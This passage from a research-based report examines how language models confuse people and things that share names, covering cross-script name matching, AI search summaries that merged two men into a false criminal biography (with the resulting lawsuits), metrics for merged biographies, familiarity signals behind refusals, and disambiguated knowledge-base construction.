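The copied state may make the model more likely to answer yes in general, as well as carrying information about a particular person. With Marathi questions, a state from the right person's names in Latin script worked clearly better than one from someone else's, but with Hindi and English questions there was no reliable difference. For invented people, whose names the researchers assembled from real name parts, the second name also mattered most, though the effect was weaker. The network seems to compare names at the second name whether or not it has information about the people.

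The part of the state that a probe reads also turned out to differ from the part that changes the answer. Copying only the part along the probe's direction left the margin unchanged. Copying the part along the direction to which the margin is most sensitive had about half the effect of copying the whole state. The researchers caution that the network may still use what the probe reads.

Patching needs a Latin version of the pair in question, so the researchers also tried a correction that needs no information about the people in it. From 361 training pairs, they computed the average change at the second name when one of the two names switches to Latin, and added the changes for the two names together:

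a = average of [(h_LD − h_DD) + (h_DL − h_DD)]

Here h is the hidden state at the second name, and the letters show the scripts of the first and second names, L for Latin and D for Devanagari. The researchers computed a separate vector a for each of layers 12 to 17 and rescaled these vectors to the same length. They then added each one to the hidden state at the second name in every new Devanagari pair.

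On the 120 test pairs with Marathi questions, Qwen accepted 33.5% of true pairs, up from 6.5%, and still rejected 98.5% of false pairs. With Hindi questions, it accepted 54.6% of true pairs, up from 12.2%, but its rejection of false pairs fell from 100% to 86.9%. Adding the Marathi vectors at the first name instead had almost no effect.

The gain came mostly from moving the threshold. With Marathi questions, the AUROC changed by only 0.003, which could be chance. Adding a constant to the margins raised acceptance to 31.2%, nearly as much as the vectors did. These rates count all six versions of each question separately. The researchers chose this constant under a stricter limit on false acceptances than the one that reached 80.8%, so it accepted far fewer true pairs. The vectors improved the ranking slightly within two of the three wordings, but they also raised acceptance of Latin pairs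 from 34.0% to 62.9%, so the gap between the scripts in Marathi grew by about two points. The vectors are better described as a general correction for a model that answers no too often than as a repair for Devanagari.

### Whether the model could notice the error

Qwen's margins contain much of the information needed to correct its answers, but a user can't tell from a single margin that it is too low. In the example with six pairs, a true pair had a margin of −5 and a false pair had a margin of −4. Gopal and colleagues could choose a constant because they had other pairs with known answers, which a user with only one pair lacks. For Gemma, the correction would have to go in the opposite direction.

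Asking about the same people in both scripts could reveal contradictory answers without an answer key. Qwen got 201 true pairs right in Latin but not in Devanagari, and 11 right in Devanagari but not in Latin, counting a pair as right only if the answer was correct under both meanings of A. Because Qwen almost never accepts a false pair, yes would usually be the better answer when the two scripts give different results. But this check needs the usual Latin spellings, which automatic conversion rarely produces. It would also miss the 216 true pairs that Qwen failed in every combination of scripts.

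The patching and the vectors worked much less well, or not at all, in the other models tested, so the internal account applies mainly to Qwen. All five models are also small by current standards, with at most 24 billion parameters. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found a related problem in open reasoning models with up to 235 billion parameters. They used questions about local facts that probably appear in only a few languages, such as an English question about a Serbian monastery. After controlling for how well each model reads the question's language, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question's language and the fact's original language shared a script. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference.

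Failing to match names explains part of this, but apparently not most of it. When Bandarkar and colleagues started the models' reasoning with the key name in its original script, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions in a different script and by 0.5 points on other questions.

Some newer models avoid many wrong answers by declining to decide. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could tell if two names from sources on the Mongol world, often in different scripts, belonged to one person. The models could also answer "ambiguous". Given only the names, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol decided on 13 of 316 pairs and was right each time. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash decided on 17%, also without a mistake. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided on every pair and was right 67% of the time. An abstention leaves a true pair unmatched, as Qwen2.5's false no does, but the user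 learns that more evidence is needed.

The models did much better with more evidence. For 108 of the pairs, Chen and Zhang added a short description of each person, based on a source linked to that use of the name. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 4.6% correct to 99.1%, Gemini from 20.4% to 100% and Qwen3-8B from 75.0% to 88.0%. Chen and Zhang had chosen pairs with independent sources for both names, so records with less evidence would be harder.

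The descriptions mattered most for different people with identically written names, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. On five such pairs, the five models gave no right answers from the names alone, but 24 out of 25 with the descriptions. Adding names can also cause mistakes. Qwen3-8B correctly kept ten pairs of people apart when it was given only the descriptions, but merged them when it was also given the names.

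## Several people with one name: false biographies and search summaries

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in eastern Canada, planned to play on 19 December 2025 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The community cancelled the concert after people there read a false claim on Google that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. The claim came from an *AI Overview*, a summary of web pages, written by a language model, that Google shows with its search results. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the overview had blended MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador.

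This was a merge error, and it had immediate consequences. The First Nation apologised to MacIsaac in a letter, blaming "mistaken identity caused by an AI error". The only charge against him that The Globe and Mail could find in public records was for possessing cannabis more than twenty years earlier, and it ended in a discharge.

### The lawsuit

In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for at least $1.5 million. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), he alleges in his statement of claim that the overview also described him as listed on a sex offender registry for 20 years. He blames a "defective design" and argues that Google should not have less liability for its software than for a human spokesperson who made the same statements.

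A Google spokesperson responded in general terms, telling The Globe and Mail that overviews change often and that the company uses examples of misinterpreted web content or missed context to improve its systems. Accounts conflict on whether Google apologised. In The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), MacIsaac says that Google apologised. But according to the statement of claim, as quoted by the Canadian radio station CKOM, Google offered no apology and never contacted him.

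MacIsaac's side filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, so no court will settle the matter in this lawsuit. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the notice gives no reason, neither side answered questions about it, and no court had tested any of the claims.

### How a summary merges two people

Google didn't explain in its statement how the error happened, but the general method, *retrieval-augmented generation*, has a known weakness. A program searches a collection of texts for passages related to the query, and a language model then writes an answer from those passages.

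The search step retrieves passages that resemble the query. A report about another MacIsaac resembles a query about Ashley MacIsaac because the surname matches, and the comparison doesn't require all the results to be about the same person.

Many systems also store web pages in short pieces. A newspaper report of a trial usually gives the defendant's full name, age and home town near the top and only the surname after that, so a piece from the middle might mention only that "MacIsaac" received a prison sentence. The details that would distinguish him from the fiddler are in another piece, which the search may not have returned.

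The language model must then combine these pieces into one readable paragraph about one person. When it writes "he" in the second sentence, it treats the two men as one. Recanati calls this step "trading upon identity."

### When every sentence is true of somebody

Fact-checkers can miss that a biography merges different people if they check one sentence at a time. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a short biography of Dick Hanley by Llama 2 13B, which says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is right for Dick Hanley the swimmer, and the death year is right for the Dick Hanley involved in American football. Wikipedia supports every statement in the biography, even though the statements are about two different men.

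To study such cases, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names that each belong to several people or things on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, a search program found the five most relevant 100-word passages, and a language model had to write a biography from them. The passages covered an average of 2.2 people with that name. The models also received each passage's title, which often included a label such as "(Swimmer)", so they had more help than a model that reads untitled fragments of news reports.

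A common way to score such texts is *FActScore*, which splits a text into short statements and counts how many of them a reference source supports:

FActScore = (number of statements that any page supports) / (number of statements)

Chiang and Lee's version, *D-FActScore*, adds two steps. It first groups the statements according to whom a reader without other information would think they describe. For each group it then finds the one Wikipedia entry that fits best and checks the whole group against that entry alone:

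D-FActScore = (number of statements that their group's own page supports) / (number of statements)

Suppose a model writes that Michael Jordan was born in 1963, played for the Bulls, won six championships and taught at Berkeley. Each statement is true of either the basketball player or the Berkeley professor, so the FActScore is 4/4. But a reader would take all four to be about one man. D-FActScore checks them all against the page of the person who fits best, here the basketball player. His page doesn't support the job at Berkeley, so the D-FActScore is 3/4.

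Three freelance fact-checkers scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies nearly always appeared to describe one person, but they contained facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences accurately from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at separating facts about different people.

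A larger model hardly helped. Chiang and Lee scored all 500 names with an automatic version of the method, which is more lenient than the human checkers. Llama 2's score rose from 86.0% with 13 billion parameters to 86.4% with 70 billion. The larger model included facts about more people but didn't distinguish them any better.

Fame doesn't seem to protect people much from being left out either. When a model wrote about only one of several people in its passages, it chose the person with the most-visited Wikipedia page only 45 to 55% of the time.

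D-FActScore counts every statement equally, however much harm a false one could do, which is a weakness in cases like MacIsaac's. A biography with nineteen correct statements about his music and one that attributes another man's conviction to him would score 95%.

*Citation recall*, another common score, can also miss this kind of error. It measures the share of sentences that the cited pages support, so a merged biography could get a perfect score by citing the swimmer's page for the birth and the football page for the death. Chiang and Lee infer this from the score's definition. They didn't observe it because their models cited too poorly, with citation recall between 55% and 73%.

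The bigger obstacle to using D-FActScore on a search engine is that the metric needs a reference source already sorted by person. Wikipedia gives each Dick Hanley his own page. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages concern the same person, which is the task the summary got wrong. Chiang and Lee note that for a doctoral student who isn't on Wikipedia, a checker might find one career profile and several publication lists under the student's name, and would have to look for links between them, for example through a personal homepage.

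### Where was Judge Day born?

In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested short answers to questions instead of biographies. They looked for pairs of Wikipedia passages that discuss similar subjects but are about different entities with the same name, and had a language model write a question that each passage answers differently. They then searched the pages of other entities with that name for more answers. This produced 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. When they checked 100 questions by hand, they found wrong answers in 4% and passages that discussed more than one of the entities in 2%.

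One question is which state Judge Day was born in. Wikipedia has three judges with that name, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. Lee and colleagues sort answers into complete ones and four kinds of incomplete ones. The table shows how often models gave each kind when their input contained only passages with a valid answer. The last column shows the results for GPT-4 when it was also given two worked examples of complete answers.

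| Kind of answer | Example for Judge Day | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All three judges by full name, each with his state | 13% | 33% | 7% | 39% | 59% |
| Partial | One or two judges by full name, with their states | 34% | 42% | 47% | 25% | 24% |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio" | 23% | 4% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
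| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" | 23% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 13% |
| None | No state | 8% | 2% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the worst kind. An ambiguous answer can be useful if nearly everyone who asks means the same person, and a partial answer is correct but incomplete. When given no examples, every model in the study, including a smaller Llama model, merged entities in about a fifth of its answers. The models differed much more in how often they gave a complete answer.

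Some merges should be easy to notice. When asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate, the smaller Llama said he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. It had combined Joseph Grundy with Felix Grundy, who lived a century earlier. A simple check of the dates would catch this error, but a similar check could not catch a mix-up of three judges' birthplaces if the answer mentioned only one birthplace. It would also miss another person's sexual assault conviction in a musician's biography, because the conviction doesn't contradict a career in music.

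GPT-3.5 did best in Chiang and Lee's test of biographies but gave the fewest complete answers in AmbigDocs. Length may explain part of the difference. Its answers in AmbigDocs averaged only 18 words and often gave only one correct answer, whereas a biography can be long enough to introduce several people.

The two studies also got different results from worked examples, apparently because the examples themselves differed. Chiang and Lee's examples each described just one of the people with an ambiguous name, and they didn't improve the biographies. The examples in AmbigDocs listed everyone who shared the name, and they raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by 20 percentage points. Models seem to learn from an example what a good answer looks like, and an example that describes one person without mentioning the others doesn't show them how to present more than one.

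All these models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models can do much better when given the evidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the Mongol names once it had a short description of each person. But the error still reached the public in December 2025, in the MacIsaac overview. The cause may have been passages that didn't describe the two people, more than the model's ability to tell them apart when they are described.

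### The Munich publishers

A month after MacIsaac lost his concert, a similar error involved two companies. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested this search to anyone who typed the company's name. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* names the companies as Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The article quotes the AI overview's reply: "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices."

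The overview accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps, demanding money that customers had already paid and ignoring their letters. It also claimed that they often changed their names and web addresses to make themselves hard to identify. The source was a law firm's warning, which the publishers said was about other companies unconnected to them. The claim about changing names could make a merge like this harder to notice, because a reader who opens the source and finds a different company's name may assume that the publishers changed theirs.

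They applied for an injunction, and Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of it on 28 May. Google must not repeat the listed claims about the publishers in its overviews, and each violation can cost it up to €250,000. The court rejected the rest of the application, and the publishers have to pay a fifth of the court costs.

The main legal dispute was whether the overview counts as Google's own statement. Google argued that it only displays other people's information automatically, as a search engine does, and so would be liable only after someone had pointed out an obvious violation. It said the publishers' complaint had not done this, because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected to the other companies. If a court accepts this argument, the victim of a merge has to prove to the search engine that two entities are different before the search engine has to act.

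The court instead held Google directly liable, ruling that an overview is "its own content" and not just a display of search results. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's reasons: overviews use their own words, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would leave people without a remedy against machine-generated falsehoods. The second reason fits a merge well. The law firm warned about one company and other pages described the publishers, but only the overview said that the publishers ran a scam.

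Google also argued that it was unclear why either company could complain, since the overview didn't name the parent company and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets. The court replied that the overview of 20 January named both companies, so readers could identify them. The dispute resembles the philosophers' question of whom a merged file is about. The court considered whom readers would take the text to describe, rather than where its facts came from.

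Some of the content may have been about the right company. Google submitted customer reviews that accused the publishers of failing to deliver subscriptions, sending unjustified reminders and changing names. A merged text can combine fair complaints about one business with accusations against another, and someone who checks it sentence by sentence will find support for both.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant quickly and on weaker proof than a full trial requires. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google has appealed, and that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in early June, in a different context. The Berlin court treated overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability.

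In Canada the question remains open because MacIsaac withdrew. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2011 that merely linking to a defamatory statement doesn't count as publishing it. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer who wasn't involved in the case, told the National Post that he found it hard to imagine Google not being considered the publisher of the overview, since the overview is Google's own summary.

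### Remedies before and after the error

When a question is unclear, a chatbot can ask which Senator Grundy the user means, and a user who knows roughly when he lived can answer. This would probably not have helped MacIsaac, because anyone who types "Ashley MacIsaac" has already said which MacIsaac they mean. The confusion came from the pages the system had collected, and the user can't resolve that by repeating the question. The system has to check whether each passage is about the fiddler.

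Listing all the candidates, as in a complete answer about Judge Day, at least tells readers that more than one person has the name. But a model can list only the people its search has found. When Lee and colleagues let a search program choose five passages for each question, an average of only 1.2 came from the set known to contain the answers. GPT-4's score for giving each answer together with the right entity fell from 0.47 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Listing can also produce a split error if one person appears under two names. A list that puts a musician next to a sex offender with the same surname may still give a hurried reader the wrong impression.

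A system could also report the information from each source separately. AmbigDocs offers some indirect support for this approach. When Lee and colleagues gave the models one passage at a time, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 on the same measure, compared with 0.23 to 0.47 when they had several passages at once. Part of the improvement comes from easier scoring, since an answer about a single passage could use the shared name without specifying which person. Still, the models could mostly find the right fact in a passage, so much of the difficulty lay in combining passages.

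Separate answers keep each claim with its source, so a reader can discover that a conviction comes from a report about a man in Newfoundland. But the reader has to work out which person each source describes. Clifton van der Linden, a researcher at McMaster University, told The Globe and Mail that ordinary users tend to see AI summaries as authoritative, which suggests that many won't check. The Munich overview linked to the law firm's warning, but the text above the link was still wrong.

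These three methods all work before anyone has read a false claim. Complaints come afterwards, and both cases show that they can work unevenly. After MacIsaac made the error public, a search for his name alone no longer produced an AI biography. But a search for his name with a town connected to the other man still returned the claim that he had been "convicted of sexual assault", until Google removed that too.

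The Munich publishers sent a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced an overview much like the original. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

Such gaps occur partly because an overview depends on the wording of the search and the pages it brings up. A database that gives each person an identifier can store a correction in one place. If a search engine has no such record behind its summaries, correcting the summary for one query may not correct it for the next. But as with the boxes, the error doesn't overwrite anything, so the system can write a correct summary as soon as it separates the pages about the two MacIsaacs.

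Later overviews did separate them. By May 2026, according to the National Post, a search for the other man's crimes returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. Some overviews about the Munich publisher likewise warned readers not to confuse it with a dubious company in similar contexts. News coverage may have helped in MacIsaac's case, because web pages now stated outright that the two men are different. Someone without a public profile is unlikely to get such coverage, and MacIsaac said he sued partly to protect such people.

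An injunction like the one in Munich gives the search engine a reason to prevent the false claims however the search is worded, not just for the wording in the complaint. It protects only the companies that went to court, covers only the claims they listed, and doesn't bind other search engines.

A correction or an injunction does not reach people who have already read the summary and acted on it. The First Nation told MacIsaac why it had cancelled, so he could show that the claim was false, and it invited him to perform there in future. He told The Globe and Mail that other promoters may have read the same claim and decided not to book him without his knowing.

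## Familiar names: can a model tell whom it knows?

A chatbot that answers without searching has only its weights to draw on, so it needs a way to determine whether they contain enough about a person to answer. If the name never occurred in its training text, it should decline. Researchers have found signals inside language models that influence whether the model answers or declines. These signals respond to how familiar a name is, which doesn't guarantee that the model has the facts or has identified the right person.

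### A signal for known names

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because the network spreads many pieces of information over the same numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to break a hidden state x into parts that are easier to interpret. It rewrites the state as a weighted sum of fixed directions, plus a constant b:

x ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + …

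There are many more directions than there are numbers in x, but for any one state nearly all the weights a_j are zero. Training keeps most weights at zero by penalising both reconstruction error and the number of non-zero weights. Each direction d_j is called a *feature*, and it is active when its weight is above zero. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. They can then test its effect by *steering*, which means adding more of d_j to the hidden state while the model runs.

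Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to search Google's Gemma 2 models for features that separate known names from unknown ones. They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, or the reverse. To avoid picking a feature that only worked for films, they chose the one whose worst score across the four types was highest.

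The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one was active on "Michael Jordan", and another was active on both the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

Steering the model with these features changed whether it answered. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature, the chat version of the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Adding the known-name feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it normally declined to discuss. The researchers had found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline, so the later training seems to have used a signal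 that already existed.

The features also influence whether the model looks up facts. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts from the last token of a name to the place where the answer begins, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for famous names. However, the researchers had to make large changes, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects on refusal were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

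### When the name is familiar and the facts are missing

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which appears to decline to answer by default. Any question from a user activates features that lead to a refusal, and names activate features for unfamiliar names by default. Features for known people and known answers suppress both. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because nothing suppresses the refusal, but it answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

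When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. In the reverse experiment, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

This design can fail when a model has seen a name often but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku made a binding error by naming a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. It declined to answer when asked the same about a less famous researcher. Some of the known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about him too. His name probably switched off the refusal even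 though Haiku couldn't recall his papers. This is a single example, but it shows how fame could make an invented answer more likely.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs in a model's hidden states, just before it answered, that the answer would be wrong. They used only questions that the model didn't decline. In an older small Gemma model, the best feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. That feature also responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a police statement that a cause is still under investigation. A developer could use such a signal to send doubtful questions to a search engine, but it would miss many errors and flag some correct answers.

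### Degrees of familiarity

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether familiarity comes in degrees. The dataset contained 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia readership, and 240 invented ones with names of similar token length. Brzezinka gave twelve models from four families a question such as "Who is X?" in Polish and applied a probe to the hidden state at the last token, before any answer.

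In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A program using only spelling reached 0.79, so the probe was detecting more than how natural a name looks, though perhaps not much more in the weakest case.

In Bielik and PLLuM, two model families trained heavily on Polish, the probe's score rose with popularity, measured by readership. The average correlations were 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Training on Polish text seems to be the cause, because two PLLuM models had higher correlations than the models they were built from (0.28 compared with 0.10, and 0.36 compared with 0.19). In Qwen3, adding parameters made little difference to the correlation.

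A model can have a familiarity signal without acting on it. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers and never declined, even when asked about invented people. In the starkest case, Qwen3-14B's hidden states separated real from invented names fairly well, yet the model answered correctly only 16% of the time about the most-read tenth of the real ones. Its hidden states could indicate that someone exists even when it had no usable facts about them. Similarly, Qwen2.5 didn't use the identity information it had when answering about Devanagari names.

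Gemma-4-12B did decline, and Brzezinka could steer it to decline more or less often. Pushing well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal and wrecked the text instead. The experiment used 42 athletes per group, and the steering direction came from the same athletes, so the effect may be smaller on new names. Without steering, the model's refusals also depend on more than familiarity. It declined 52 to 64% of the time about real people in the three professions but only 3% of the time about cities.

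### Asking models whom they know best

Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so it would be easier to ask the model how well it knows someone. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested whether the answers can be trusted.

To get an independent measure of what models know, *NameRank* first asked 36 models about each of 4,685 people and things, giving the name and a short description. Another model judged each reply and counted it as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact that the answering model could not have guessed or taken from the description. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that recognised it. Named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, ordinary working researchers 0.40 and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. Invented people scored close to zero.

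They then took 400 of the real entities and 30 invented ones and formed 3,350 pairs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of the two they knew more about, or answer that they knew both equally or neither. A *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way of turning such comparisons into a ranking, gave each entity i a strength s_i, chosen so that the predicted choices fit the actual ones as well as possible:

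probability of choosing i over j = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Li and Shi used a version that also allows for ties. Averaged over the three models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with NameRank. To find out what the models' choices reflected, they compared each model's ranking with several other measures:

| Compared with | Correlation for the three models |
|---|---|
| Share of the 36 models that know the entity | 0.72 to 0.76 |
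| How fully the models that know the entity describe it | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| How fully the model itself describes it, among entities it knows | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| The rankings of the other two models | 0.90 to 0.91 |

Each model's ranking therefore agreed closely with the other models' rankings and hardly at all with its own record. Li and Shi conclude that the models' answers reflect a general sense of fame, which they all learned from similar training text, rather than what each model has stored.

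The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The measure of each model's own knowledge uses one reply per entity, scored by how much of a reference answer it covered. A detailed reference answer is harder to cover than a vague one, so a low score can result from the reference answer as much as from gaps in the model's knowledge. Li and Shi warn against using these scores to compare a model's depth of knowledge about different entities. The agreement between different companies' models is also ambiguous. Models trained on similar text would produce similar rankings even if each relied on its own familiarity signal, as long as that signal reflected how often a name occurs in training text.

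The models were much better at telling whether they knew an entity at all. When a model knew only one entity in a pair, it chose that one 63 to 74% of the time and the other 9 to 14%, and mostly abstained in the remaining cases. In 684 pairs of an invented entity and a known one, a model chose the invented one only once. Li and Shi also examined pairs in which the entity the model didn't know was the more famous one. A model that judged only by fame would choose the famous one, but the three models did so in at most 9% of cases and abstained in 35 to 64%. There were only 26, 14 and 69 such pairs for the three models, but the results suggest that a model can tell to some extent which entities it doesn't know, even if its ranking of those it does know is of little use.

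### Words that a model has but can't produce

A model can fail to answer even when it has the information. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, studied this with ordinary words, using an approach similar to tip-of-the-tongue experiments on people. They gave six open models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word that matched each one. They left out proper names, so the results apply to names only by analogy.

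When given a definition of "unilateralism", for example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. But it picked "unilateralism" from four options, and when told that the word begins with "u", it produced the word in all 20 further attempts.

Across the models, 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese ones never appeared in 21 attempts. For those words, the researchers compared a hint with a plain retry:

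| After 21 failures | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The hint added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. The model may have retrieved a stored word or searched its vocabulary for any word that fitted both the definition and the letter. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, but in both cases the model had failed to produce a word that it could produce with a hint.

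The models' own reports were again unreliable. Given the option to reply that they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, they did so about equally often whether or not they could recognise the word among four options. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would find the word no better than chance. Signals computed from the models, such as how much 20 sampled answers varied, did distinguish failures from successes, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84. But the failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted failure better than any probe of the hidden states. Probes may therefore be detecting, in large part, how hard a word is in general, and the same caution applies to probes that detect familiarity with names.

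### Which Michael Jordan?

Ferrando and colleagues used Michael Jordan as an example of a known name, as did the researchers at Anthropic. Neither experiment tested whether the model could tell which Michael Jordan the user meant. If someone asks about a local dentist named Michael Jordan, the familiar name may suppress the refusal, and the model may describe the basketball player. A signal that prevents a model from inventing biographies of strangers could therefore make it more likely to merge a stranger with a famous person of the same name.

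Li and Shi avoided the problem by describing each person, such as the Wei Zhang who is a mathematics professor at MIT. A biography of a different Wei Zhang scored zero. Such errors are hard to detect by topic alone. Replies that failed to show recognition were still close in content to the reference answers. Their average similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.88 for successful replies. The most misleading failures were confident, invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

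To ask which person or thing a user means, a model needs some indication that more than one shares the name. No published study appears to have looked for such a signal inside a model and tested whether it affects the answer. Sakata and colleagues found separate clusters for ambiguous names, but the surrounding text in their experiments indicated who was meant, so their finding doesn't settle the question.

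The closest work is on ambiguous questions. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes on three open models and identified ambiguous questions with 91 to 97% accuracy. As little as one number in the hidden state carried much of the signal, and adjusting a few such numbers made the models more likely to decline or ask for clarification. But many of the ambiguous questions lacked a date or place that the clear ones included, so the probes may partly have detected missing details. The study doesn't test shared names separately.

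*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) includes shared names in its tests of ambiguity detection. Some of its questions mention "Billy Preston" without saying whether they mean the basketball player or the musician. Detecting that such a question is ambiguous is close to detecting that several people share the name, although a model can also detect the ambiguity from the question's wording.

A direct test would compare names that are equally familiar to a model but differ in how many people have them. Otherwise, a probe might only detect how often a name occurs. Chiang and Lee's 500 shared names could serve as one of the two groups. Steering the signal the probe finds would then show whether it affects when the model asks which person the user means.

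## Building a database of people and things: wrong merges, duplicates and repair

The builders of a database have to decide, for each name, whether to use an existing entry or create a new one. A chatbot can answer a question about Michael Jordan without settling which person the name refers to, but every new fact in a database has to go into some entry. A wrong decision either merges different people or things into one entry or creates a duplicate, and the error stays in the database until someone finds and repairs it.

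### Munich the city and Munich the film

In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe GPTKB 2.0, a database they drew entirely from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the people and things those facts mentioned, and so on. The database stores each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as [Europe, hasMajorCity, Munich].

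Earlier databases of this kind mostly used the name itself as the identifier. But GPT-5.1 uses "Munich" for both the city and, in the triple [Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich], a 2005 film by Steven Spielberg. A database that identifies things by name puts the city and the film in one entry, so a request for facts about "Munich" could return facts about either. It also splits one French region into two entries, "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region".

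Hu and colleagues blame the fact that language models have no built-in representation of entities. This seems too strong, since Sakata and colleagues found that the hidden states for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state become distinct within a few layers. But the model's output contains only the word "Georgia", so a program that collects its answers has to work out again which place the word refers to.

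In GPTKB 2.0, every entity has an identifier, a label (its usual name), a one-sentence description and a list of aliases. The city of Munich (E21335) and the film Munich (E854833) both have the label "Munich", but their descriptions distinguish them.

### Match, create or leave open

The program adds to the database in five steps:

1. It gives GPT-5.1 an entity's label and description and asks for triples. With the description of the city in the request, the model has no reason to return facts about the film.
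2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, determines whether the object of each triple is a named entity or a plain value, such as a date. It needs the whole triple for this, because "01099" is both a postcode in Dresden and the name of a band.
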